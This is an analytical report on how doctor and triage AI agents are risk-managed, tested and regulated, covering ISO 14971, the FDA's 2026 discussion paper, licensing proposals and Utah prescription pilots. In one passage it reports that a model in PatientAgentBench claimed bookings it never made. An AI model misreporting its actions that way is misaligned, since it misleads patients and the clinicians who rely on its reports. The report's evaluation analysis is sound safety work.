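ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as falsely reassuring advice. A hazardous situation occurs when someone is exposed to the hazard, as when a patient having a heart attack relies on that advice. Harm is the injury that may follow. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has taken measures to reduce it.

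IEC 62304 sorts software into classes A, B and C, which are separate from the legal device classes. Software belongs in class C if it could contribute to a death or serious injury and nothing outside the software reduces that risk enough. A triage agent that advises patients directly would normally be in class C, because a missed heart attack can kill and no clinician reads the advice first. Class C software requires the most detailed design records.

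The foundation model is hard to document in these records. IEC 62304 treats a ready-made component as "software of unknown provenance". The maker has to specify what the component must do, record its exact version and check the supplier's published list of known faults. That works for an ordinary software library, which has numbered releases and a bug list. Model developers describe general weaknesses, such as invented facts, but they can't list every message that will trigger them.

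Usability tests are usually small. The FDA's guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. That is enough to find wording that confuses many people. But if all 15 understand the advice to call an ambulance, as many as 18% of users could still misunderstand it.

For clinical evaluation in the EU, the maker of a triage agent would have to show that the symptoms it relies on indicate urgent illness, that the software processes them correctly, and that its advice works for the intended patients. Tests with written cases mostly provide evidence about the processing.

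### A missed heart attack in the risk file

The maker's risk file records each hazard and what the maker did about it. For the 62-year-old woman who types that she has indigestion, the hazard is advice to book a routine appointment, and the cause is that the agent accepts her diagnosis without asking about sweating. If she is having a heart attack and relies on the advice, she is in a hazardous situation. The harm is heart damage or death from delayed treatment.

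The maker then estimates how often this would happen. Suppose a service has a million consultations a year, 1,000 of them with people having a heart attack. If the agent misses 6.9% of these, as Verily's agent did with urgent cases generally, 69 people get advice that is not urgent enough. Some will go to hospital anyway, as 10.8% of the NHS 111 callers directed elsewhere did, which leaves about 62 in the hazardous situation. If the delay seriously harms one in ten of them, the service causes about six serious injuries or deaths a year. (The 1,000 heart attacks and the one in ten are invented.)

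Under ISO 14971, a maker should first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings only for the risks that remain. The maker must also verify that each control is in place and works.

| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Design:** program code blocks any advice below emergency care until the patient has answered questions about sweating, breathlessness and spreading pain | Software tests that leave out each answer in turn | Share of heart attack cases in which the agent obtains every decisive fact |
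| **Protection:** a separate program checks the conversation for signs of a heart attack before the patient sees the advice | Logs showing that the check ran every time | Share of planted errors that it catches, and how often it raises a false alarm |
| **Warning:** each nonurgent reply lists the symptoms that mean she should call an ambulance | Inspection of the replies | A usability test in which people explain what they would do if those symptoms appeared |

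Suppose the design change and the check reduce the miss rate from 6.9% to 2%. The agent would then miss 20 heart attacks a year instead of 69, and about two people would come to serious harm instead of six. To show that the rate is below 2% under Verily's statistical rule, the maker would have to test at least 183 heart attack cases without a miss. Verily's test had 406 urgent cases of all kinds.

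The maker also has to assess any risks that the controls create. If 50,000 other patients have similar symptoms and the controls send an extra 5% of them to hospital, the service causes 2,500 more needless visits to catch 49 more heart attacks. That is about 51 needless visits for each extra heart attack caught, which is worthwhile only if missing a heart attack is judged worse than 51 needless visits.

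The standard sets no numerical limit for acceptable residual risk, so the maker has to set its own criteria. If a risk exceeds them and further controls are impractical, the maker may argue that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. After release, it has to update the file with complaints and incidents. Many of those involving a doctor agent will never be reported to the maker, because a hospital treating the woman may not know that an app told her to wait.

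### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026. The 30-page discussion paper contains 26 questions for the public and is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA says the paper does not communicate even proposed expectations for the evidence in future applications, and it leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. A company therefore can't expect clearance just for running the tests in the paper, and no rule requires it to run them.

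Several law firms and consultancies have published detailed accounts of the paper. They all sell services to device makers, so they have an interest in presenting it as important, but their accounts largely agree.

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), this axis has four positions: giving information without directing the user, directing the user to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics and Crowell & Moring report examples that show how the two combine:

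| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the patient | Recommends hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs an emergency department |
| Takes action | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

By this reasoning, Verily's agent is a high-risk product even though it only gives advice. Nolla's acne agent would count as more independent after its first 100 patients, when physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance. The FDA would also judge a conversation by where it realistically leads as well as how it starts.

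*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. They match only partly, because independence affects the chance that nobody stops an error but not how often the agent makes one. An autonomous agent that is wrong once in 10,000 cases could harm fewer people than a supervised one that is wrong once in ten, if the supervisors miss most of the errors. A maker therefore needs measured error rates to complete its risk file.

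In its proposal, the FDA also doesn't tell makers how much evidence each region of the grid would require, how the grid relates to the three device classes, or which functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out.

### Ten elements to benchmark

Before release, the FDA would first want benchmarking, meaning reusable tests that don't involve patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements. The letters stand for safety (S), clinical proficiency (E), generalisability (R) and agentic conduct (A).

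| Element | What a test would examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | How soon the agent escalates as a case develops, and whether it escalates too little or too much |
| S.2 Staying in scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation draws it outside its task, and whether it refuses too often |
| S.3 Uncertainty and deferral | Whether it is falsely confident when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
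| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| E.2 Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, the range of possible causes and premature closure |
| E.3 Quantities | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| E.4 Communication | Whether patients understand the advice, and whether the wording pressures them or encourages overreliance |
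| R.1 Reliability | Repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of the facts and long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
| A.1 Conduct with tools | Safe planning, noticing tool errors and asking a human before an irreversible action |

S.1 is more demanding than most existing triage tests because it also covers how soon an agent recognises an emergency that develops slowly, such as appendicitis or sepsis.

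Not every element would apply to every product. A symptom guide without tools would not need A.1, while an agent that renews prescriptions would need both A.1 and E.3.

The maker would test the finished product as patients will use it, with its instructions, safeguards and interface. Scores for the foundation model alone would not be enough.

The FDA also suggests that the maker fix the methods and pass marks in advance, and that the people who judge the answers be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The same independence would apply to a language-model grader. The comparison of triage tools by Heerschap and colleagues would not meet this standard, because GPT-5.2 both ran and graded one of the tools. The FDA recognises that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data, may have become too easy or may not represent real patients. According to the law firm WSGR,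 the agency asks whether outside organisations could keep test cases secret and carry out part of the assessment.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can't fully show how a product performs with its users, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. Published studies of AI medical tools provide a rough example of each.

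| Form | Closest published example | Main limit of that example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on past patient inputs | 2,000 text messages from Medicaid patients | The tools could not ask a question |
| Shadow deployment, with outputs hidden from care | The French tool that wrote histories in the background | Doctors asked the questions |
| Conversations with trained actors | Google's physician-centred AMIE | The actors were not ill |
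| Clinicians' judgement of real cases | Doctronic's 500 telehealth visits | Nobody measured recovery |
| Prospective study, sometimes randomised | AMIE in the Boston clinic | Staff had screened out emergencies |

The FDA does not think every product needs a prospective study. A study lower on the list can be more informative about missed emergencies. The Medicaid messages contained 165 hazards, whereas the Boston study may have included no emergencies, so its greater realism did not help measure how often AMIE misses one. A maker should first choose a type of study that includes enough dangerous cases, then use another type to find out whether patients can use the product.

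Lenz notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation. Device makers already have to verify that a product meets its written requirements and validate that it meets its users' needs. She thinks it is too early to tell whether the new terms will clarify or confuse, particularly for products that combine generative AI with other functions.

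### The five properties and the duties they serve

The table lists the main properties of a doctor agent alongside the FDA's proposed elements and existing duties. The AI Act duties apply only to agents that count as high-risk, and the dates from which they apply are still under revision.

| Property | FDA element | Existing duty | Evidence today | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | S.1 | ISO 14971: show that risk controls work | Verily's agent missed 6.9% of urgent synthetic cases | No reliable miss rate from unsupervised use, and no agreed limit |
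| Completeness | E.2 | IEC 62304: test against written requirements; EU clinical evaluation | The best of four 2025 models covered about 52% of the items on expert-approved lists | Average scores don't show whether the agent obtained every decisive fact |
| Stability | R.1, R.2 | AI Act: accuracy and robustness; IEC 62304: version records | ChatGPT-5.5 gave consistent advice in 94% of repeated questions about breathing | Only two runs per question, without a fixed version |
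| Deferral | S.2, S.3 | AI Act: human oversight; IEC 62366-1: usability | Chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 psychiatric emergencies that they missed | Few tests of the agent together with the clinician who takes over |
| Actions | A.1 | ISO 14971; IEC 62304: test the whole system | Ten models completed tasks in at least 93% of simulated conversations but passed on triage in only 32% to 88% | Little evidence on wrong bookings or prescriptions in real services |

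These results come from different products, so no company could combine them into a safety case for its own product, but they do show which methods are most mature. Researchers can already measure undertriage with a defined denominator and an interval, and a maker could put that figure directly into a risk file. Completeness is harder to use because its usual score, such as "the agent covered 52% of the checklist," doesn't correspond to a hazard. A more useful result would be "the agent asked about blood thinners in 97% of head injury cases."

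Tests of deferral match their regulatory requirement least closely. The AI Act's human oversight requirement concerns whether people can understand the system, notice its errors and override it, but most studies measure only the agent's confidence or only the clinician's accuracy. WSGR reports that the FDA recognises this problem and notes that it may sometimes be right to test the clinician and the AI together. A review queue with planted errors would do this.

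### Where the requirements fit badly

Conventional device testing starts from a specification. An insulin calculator has a limited set of inputs, and its maker can write down the correct dose for each combination it tests. Nobody can list everything a patient might type to a doctor agent, so the FDA's approach, as Innolitics describes it, is to test the agent's abilities on a sample of cases, much as examiners test doctors. But the pass marks for those tests should come from the product's written requirements, and Lenz points out that the agency doesn't discuss how to write them for generative AI. She argues that this question should come first.

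A workable requirement would describe a result for a defined group of patients, such as "for adults with chest or upper abdominal pain, the agent asks about sweating and breathlessness before it advises anything less than emergency care". A tester can check this however the patient words the complaint. But like hazard-based test cases, such requirements cover only the dangers the maker has thought of.

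Many questions also have no single right answer. The FDA is considering comparisons with an accepted clinical standard, the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or a typical clinician in practice. The choice of comparison could decide whether a product passes. If a typical clinician, given the same chat, would miss 8% of the emergencies that a panel identifies, an agent that misses 6.9% of them would do better than the clinician but fail a 5% limit on misses measured against the panel.

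According to WSGR, the agency also asks whether it should sometimes compare a product with the care a patient would get without it, which might be a delayed appointment or nothing. This comparison could be fair for people who have no doctor, but it could also be very lenient. An agent that recognised only half of all emergencies might still do better than nothing if the patients it missed would have stayed at home anyway. The comparison would be unfair to a patient who would otherwise have called an ambulance, so a maker would need evidence of what its own users would have done without the product.

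Neither ISO 14971 nor the FDA's paper sets a limit for undertriage. The FDA would also count overtriage as a failure, but that doesn't determine how many needless visits are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency. The FDA also asks how makers should choose endpoints and sample sizes. Setting limits is harder when there are many tests. A good agent with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass all ten only 35% of the time. Regulators would have to decide which failures rule out a product and which a maker can offset with a safeguard or a narrower intended use.

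### Changes approved in advance

A new version of the foundation model can invalidate the evidence for a product, as the negative flips after updates show. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes, from having the maker document the change in its own quality system to having it get the agency's authorisation first.

If the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new application. The maker includes the plan in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result it must reach and how the change could affect the product's risks. According to Covington, the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them. UpDoc's clearance includes one. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that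 keep learning after release. They don't need another assessment for changes that the maker specified at the first one.

For a triage agent, a plan might allow a newer version of the same foundation model if the product still meets its limits for undertriage and overtriage and recognises every emergency on a list of critical cases. The plan should also limit repeated attempts. Under Verily's rule, a version with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has up to a 2.5% chance of passing. If the maker tested a new version with that miss rate every month on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passed within a year would be up to 26%. If the maker reused the same cases, developers would gradually fit the product to them.

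Such a plan covers changes the maker decides to make, but the supplier of the foundation model may also change the model without telling anyone. Lenz explains that under the US quality system rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, whereas the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct change. Covington reports that the FDA asks about contracts and technical controls that would let makers detect suppliers' updates. A contract could require a fixed version, advance notice and enough time to test the replacement before the supplier withdraws the old version.

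In 2024, Innolitics' founder proposed to the FDA a technical control in which the maker reruns a standard test every night. This would catch large changes quickly, but it could miss small ones. If an update makes an agent miss 1% of the emergencies it used to recognise, a set of 100 randomly chosen emergencies has a 37% chance of including none of the affected cases. Rerunning that set every night would then never reveal the fault. The maker should therefore keep some cases fixed, to compare versions, and replace others regularly.

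### A confidential file on the foundation model

A medical product maker that uses another company's foundation model usually can't give a regulator much information about it. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the agency, and product makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. The FDA already uses master files for other components and materials.

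Innolitics lists what the agency would like the file to contain:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of patients
- its safeguards
- the developer's commitments to announce updates
- whether audit logs are available

The commitments on updates may be the most useful item, because none of the suppliers Abraham and Bucknall examined publishes enough for outsiders to verify which model it is serving. Information on training data could also help the FDA judge whether a model was trained on the test cases.

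The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to test its finished product. Confidentiality also limits the file's value for risk management. If the developer tells only the FDA that its model tends to play down chest pain in women, the agency can ask a maker about it, but the maker can't add the problem to its own risk file or design a control for it. Developers should tell their customers about known medical failures too, and keep only trade secrets, such as architecture, confidential.

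The FDA itself asks what would make the file useful, given developers' limited incentive to disclose. Developers might take part to win business from medical companies, which may prefer a supplier whose file makes their own applications easier. This incentive works only if medical customers matter enough to a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

### Comments on the proposal and the FDA's next steps

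Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The agency received more than 500, and their advice differed widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It argues that without these, companies may describe similar products differently and reviewers will have no common standard. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to focus on avoiding a category instead of reducing risk. Both concerns are reasonable. A company could reword "go to hospital now" as "many people with these symptoms go to hospital" in the hope that it would count as information instead of directive advice, which might make patients less safe.

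The Chamber also opposes tests of general "competency" and prefers tests of particular tasks under the product's intended use. Its examples include gathering information, recognising when to escalate and responding to new facts. These closely resemble the FDA's S.1 and E.2, so the two disagree more about what a pass would imply than about which tests to run. If an agent passed a chest pain test, its maker could claim only that the agent handles chest pain. That claim describes the evidence better than a general claim of competence, but an agent that accepts any symptom would need a very large number of tests.

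The Chamber argues that the FDA should not assume a product is higher risk just because its user is a patient, and should instead consider the safeguards between the output and the decision, including any human reviewer. Symptom guidance would often still count as higher risk under this approach, because the patient acts on the advice before anyone reviews it.

Groups representing health care providers want the makers of these tools to be responsible for safety and performance, because they say the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Makers control the version, the instructions and the logs, but they often can't see what happened to the patient. Hospitals and clinics would therefore still have to supply outcomes before anyone could calculate a miss rate in real use.

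The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year and to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The latter is probably the draft it announced in January 2025, which makes recommendations for such devices throughout their life cycle (FDA, 2025). In October, US and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have published the generative AI draft.

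Past experience suggests that final rules could take much longer. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency set policy partly through decisions on individual products. The first maker to seek authorisation for a general triage agent may therefore have to negotiate error limits with the FDA, and those limits may then apply to later applicants.

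## How much must be proved before release

Testing can reduce doubt about a doctor agent but can't remove it, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to let patients use the agent. People who favour earlier release make three main arguments: that an agent can earn trust as a young doctor does, that close monitoring after release can replace some of the proof before it, and that an imperfect agent is better than what many patients have now.

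### The licensing argument

Nobody tests a young doctor on every illness she will meet. She passes exams, treats patients under supervision and then practises alone, and a licensing board can stop her if she proves dangerous. Applied to agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Like a doctor, an agent meets too many different situations for anyone to test them all in advance.
2. Exams and supervised practice are good enough evidence to let a doctor work alone.
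3. They are equally good evidence about an agent.
4. Monitoring and regular renewal of the licence will catch agents that passed but should not have.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a detailed licensing proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. In its opening, reprinted in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), they argue that the shortage of US clinicians creates urgent demand for agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman explained the process to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The agent would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases.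 If it did well, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that clinic, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. The licence would last a year or two. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would run the system.

Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose something similar in *JAMA Health Forum*. They want agents to pass certification exams, work under expert clinicians and recertify over time, according to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026). Google develops AMIE, so it has an interest in how regulators treat such systems.

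An agent that accepts any complaint cannot be tested across its full range, but its maker chose that range. UpDoc avoided most of the problem by limiting its product to insulin.

The premise about doctors is true, but exams are only a small part of the evidence about a doctor. By the time doctors qualify, they have spent years working with patients under teachers who could have failed them. Bressman (2026) recalls in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that US medical schools varied widely in quality until the Flexner Report of 1910 led to common standards of training. AI developers have no such standards, so an exam result would have to supply more of the evidence for an agent than it does for a doctor.

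### Whether exam results generalise

People who have one medical ability tend to have the others. Someone who can recognize a heart attack in a written case can usually also ask a patient about sweating, and she knows whether she has booked an appointment. Examiners can therefore test a small sample of her abilities and assume she has the rest.

Language models do not follow this pattern. The models tested in CRAFT-MD did well on exam questions but took poor histories, and one in PatientAgentBench reported bookings it had never made. A regulator could test how well an exam predicts safety by ranking a set of models by exam score and then by how many emergencies they miss in conversation. If the two rankings differ widely, the exam is a poor guide.

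The proposed pass mark would also exclude few current models, since models already match or exceed expert scores on exam questions. Bressman favours licensing but writes that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark". He wants tests for faults that exams don't reveal, such as invented facts, excessive agreeableness and unpredictable variation.

The supervised period would then have to supply most of the evidence. If it covered 1,000 patients and 2% of them needed urgent care, the agent would see 20 emergencies. Even if it caught all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. Supporters could fairly reply that nobody measures a new doctor's miss rate either, but a doctor's mistakes affect only her own patients, while a flaw in the agent could affect everyone who uses it.

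Supervision can also make an agent's test results differ from how it would perform alone. In August 2026, Emanuel and three co-authors, including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, argued in *JAMA* that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct it probably makes the results worse, according to Medical Economics. If they are right, an agent's supervised record could understate how well it performs alone. In other cases, the record may overstate the agent's performance because doctors caught errors that would reach patients once supervision ended. The supervised period can show how the agent would perform alone only if someone records what it would have done before the clinician intervened.

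### One fault, every patient

Suppose each doctor has a 1% chance of wrongly believing that sweating with indigestion is harmless. Among 1,000 doctors, about ten will make this mistake, and about 1% of patients with these symptoms will get bad advice. Suppose a single agent then replaces all 1,000 doctors and has the same 1% chance of making the mistake. The average harm is the same, but there is a 99% chance that no patient gets the bad advice and a 1% chance that every patient with these symptoms does.

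A patient who doubts a doctor's mistaken advice can ask a second doctor, who will almost certainly know better. A second session with the same AI agent would probably repeat the error, and so might another company's product built on the same foundation model. However, a company that finds the fault can correct it for everyone within days, while retraining ten doctors whom nobody has identified could take years.

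The number of patients a doctor can see in a day limits the harm she can do. An agent has no such limit, so its licence would need to cap its consultations, for example at 10,000 until its results justify 100,000. Neither Bergman's summary nor Craven's account of Patel and Blumenthal mentions such a cap, although Bergman's restriction to one setting would have some of the same effect.

Proposals differ on what the licence would cover. According to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, an earlier plan by Bressman and colleagues would give developers a licence for the base model, with a defined scope of practice. That would repeat the mistake of testing the foundation model instead of the product. Bergman starts from the better premise that clinical risk "lives at the deployment layer". But he would renew licences every one or two years, which is too slow for software that can change every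 month. The licence should apply to a locked configuration and lapse when the maker changes it, unless the change falls within a plan agreed in advance.

Doctors also have a reason to be careful because losing a licence can end a career. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that software has no licence or professional duties, and that AI health companies try to avoid the liability doctors face. A regulator could hurt a company financially by withdrawing its product's licence, but the company could return with a new product. Bergman proposes making the clinic or hospital that uses the agent responsible too, but that would not help a patient who uses an app at home.

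At least 47 states were considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI, according to STAT News (2026). The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, has three classes of licence, four levels of autonomy and a two-year provisional period. It guarantees a decision within 90 days of a complete application. That is too short a time to collect much new evidence, so most of the learning would come from use on patients during the provisional period. AI companies are lobbying for a single national licence, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*.

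### The exchange argument

Some faults appear only when real patients use a product, and every month of further testing delays its benefits. Some people therefore argue that regulators should accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. This exchange is fair to patients only if monitoring finds dangerous faults soon after release and someone acts on them.

Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues argued for this in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Their institute's summary, EKFZ for Digital Health's *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare* (2025), describes voluntary adaptive pathways in which regulators would judge an agent continuously on data from its use. If a company misbehaved, the regulator could move its product back to the ordinary approval route. Freyer and colleagues also discuss letting agents earn autonomy as medical trainees do, but only as a long-term option,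 and they consider adaptive pathways more realistic.

Few people dispute that premarket testing misses some faults, but Bressman argues that companies should measure the known risks before release and not discover them "after harm occurs". His argument is strongest for faults that a tester could easily have found. If a company never tested its agent on a simulated heart attack, it can't say that only real patients could have revealed a fault in how the agent handles one.

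### What 500 transcripts can reveal

The argument is weakest in its premise that monitoring finds faults quickly. Suppose 2% of consultations are urgent and the agent misses 5% of those. Then one consultation in a thousand is a missed emergency (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). A random sample of 500 transcripts would contain 0.5 missed emergencies on average, so clinicians reviewing the sample would probably see none.

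| Transcripts reviewed | Urgent cases among them | Chance of no misses if the agent misses 5% | Chance of no misses if it misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 500 | 10 | 61% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 5% | 0.2% |

A review of 500 transcripts is therefore more likely than not to find no failures for an agent at Verily's 5% limit, and quite likely to find none for an agent at twice that limit. Reviewers would have to read about 20,300 transcripts to assess as many urgent cases as Verily's test did.

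Monitoring is also slow to detect deterioration. If an update raised the miss rate from 5% to 10%, reviewers would need to read about 9,000 transcripts to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 100 transcripts a week, that would take about 21 months. In that time, a service with a million consultations a year would miss more than 1,700 additional emergencies.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every miss they read, which they won't, especially when the agent never asked the decisive question.

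Patients are unlikely to report that an agent wrongly reassured them, because they may be too ill to complain or may never connect the advice with what happened later. A company that counts complaints will therefore underestimate serious errors, such as missed heart attacks, relative to minor ones, such as rude replies.

Reviewers could find more missed emergencies by concentrating on high-risk symptoms. Suppose chest and upper abdominal symptoms make up 5% of consultations but 40% of emergencies. If reviewers draw all 500 transcripts from this group, they can expect four misses, compared with 0.5 in a random sample of the same size, but they learn nothing about stroke or sepsis. A service could also check hospital records for patients it advised to stay at home, as researchers did for callers to NHS 111, which would include patients who never complain. This requires the patient's identity,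 consent and access to records from many hospitals. A company should arrange all three before release, because it can't recover them for anonymous users afterwards.

### TEMPO

The FDA is trying a version of this exchange in TEMPO, a voluntary pilot it announced in December 2025. According to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*, a company can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, for a device that helps manage a chronic condition. In return, the company must share data from real use. The FDA expects to choose up to ten US-based makers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; more advanced disease of the same kind; musculoskeletal conditions; and behavioural health.

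The agency planned to start reviewing statements of interest on January 2, 2026 and to send follow-up requests to some applicants around March 2. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a list of accepted products, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has accepted any doctor agents.

TEMPO covers only devices for clinician-supervised outpatient treatment under a particular Medicare payment model, so it excludes apps that patients use on their own. Its outcomes are also easier to monitor than missed emergencies. A clinic can measure every patient's blood pressure every few weeks. If readings have a standard deviation of about 15 points between patients, a comparison of two groups of about 140 patients each has an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Gathering evidence after release can therefore work for a chronic condition that is measured often, but good blood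 pressure results would be weak evidence about how often the same device misses a stroke.

Companies in TEMPO can also ask the FDA not to enforce its research rules on informed consent and ethics committees. If release is partly a way to gather evidence, patients should know that they are in effect taking part in a study.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further, using a "regulatory sandbox" in which the state waives some of its rules so that companies can test AI. Doctronic's prescription renewal service costs patients $4 and covers about 190 medicines. The agent confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about medical history, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor. In the first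 phase a doctor approves each renewal before it goes out, in the second doctors review renewals soon afterwards, and in the third they check a random sample.

Accounts differ on how long the first phase lasts. It covers the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), but the first 250 patients overall according to Healthesystems. If the limit is 250 patients overall, their renewals would average little more than one for each of the 190 medicines, so doctors would check some drugs once and others never. If doctors check 250 prescriptions in each class and find no serious errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the serious error rate for each class.

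From January to September 2026, the service received 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to company data obtained by local journalists and summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the figures. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

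If the reviewers checked about 600 renewals, the 13 that two doctors considered unsafe make up about 2%, and if they checked fewer, the rate is higher. At 2%, a million renewals a year would include about 20,000 that two doctors considered unsafe. A disagreement does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed, and in the pilot's first months the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that none of the disagreements it had received rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most measures of benefit for later phases.

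A report of no adverse events is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report bad outcomes only if it "becomes aware" of them. Harm from an unsuitable prescription renewal can take months to appear, and the 12-month agreement allows little follow-up of patients who renewed in the autumn.

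The agent may also lack the information it needs. Medical Economics (2026) reported at launch that the pilot excluded drugs requiring regular laboratory monitoring. Yet Nonalgorithmic notes that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, which both require blood tests for safe use. The chair of Utah's medical board said that it also includes blood thinners, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found nothing in public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They point out that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system lacks. For example, a rule to defer patients with poor kidney function does not work if the agent has no information about their kidneys.

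### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's agent, which began issuing first prescriptions for acne in Utah in October 2026, follows a similar plan on a smaller scale. Physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance after the first 100 patients, and switch from reviewing every case to reviewing weekly samples after about the 500th (accounts of the exact number differ).

The first 100 patients are enough to reveal a frequent serious error. If the agent made a serious error in one case in 20, there would be a 99% chance of seeing at least one. A rarer error, such as prescribing a cream that a pregnant patient should avoid, might occur in one case in 1,000. There would then be a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. Most of the patients affected by that error would be treated after physicians had stopped checking every case.

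The plan can still be reasonable, because the agent prescribes only topical treatments from a short list and few acne creams cause lasting harm. The same numbers would be far too small for an agent that treats chest pain. Nolla does not appear to have published results from the pilot yet. The most useful results would be how many of the first 100 prescriptions physicians changed before approving them, and why.

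Utah has meanwhile approved further pilots by Legion Health and August AI, and two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The state has also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Independent evaluation should help, because the public figures so far have come largely from the company.

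### What doctors' groups want, and the replies

When Doctronic's pilot became public, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, warned that taking physicians out of clinical decisions puts patients at risk (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 the AMA called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI rather than a ban, saying that oversight should protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping the right to prescribe, but that doesn't affect whether the warning is correct.

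Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter on April 20 asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement too late to advise on it. Its chair, Alan Smith, said that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed.

State officials refused a day later. They wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle also cited physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase in a statement to Axios (*Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*,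 2026).

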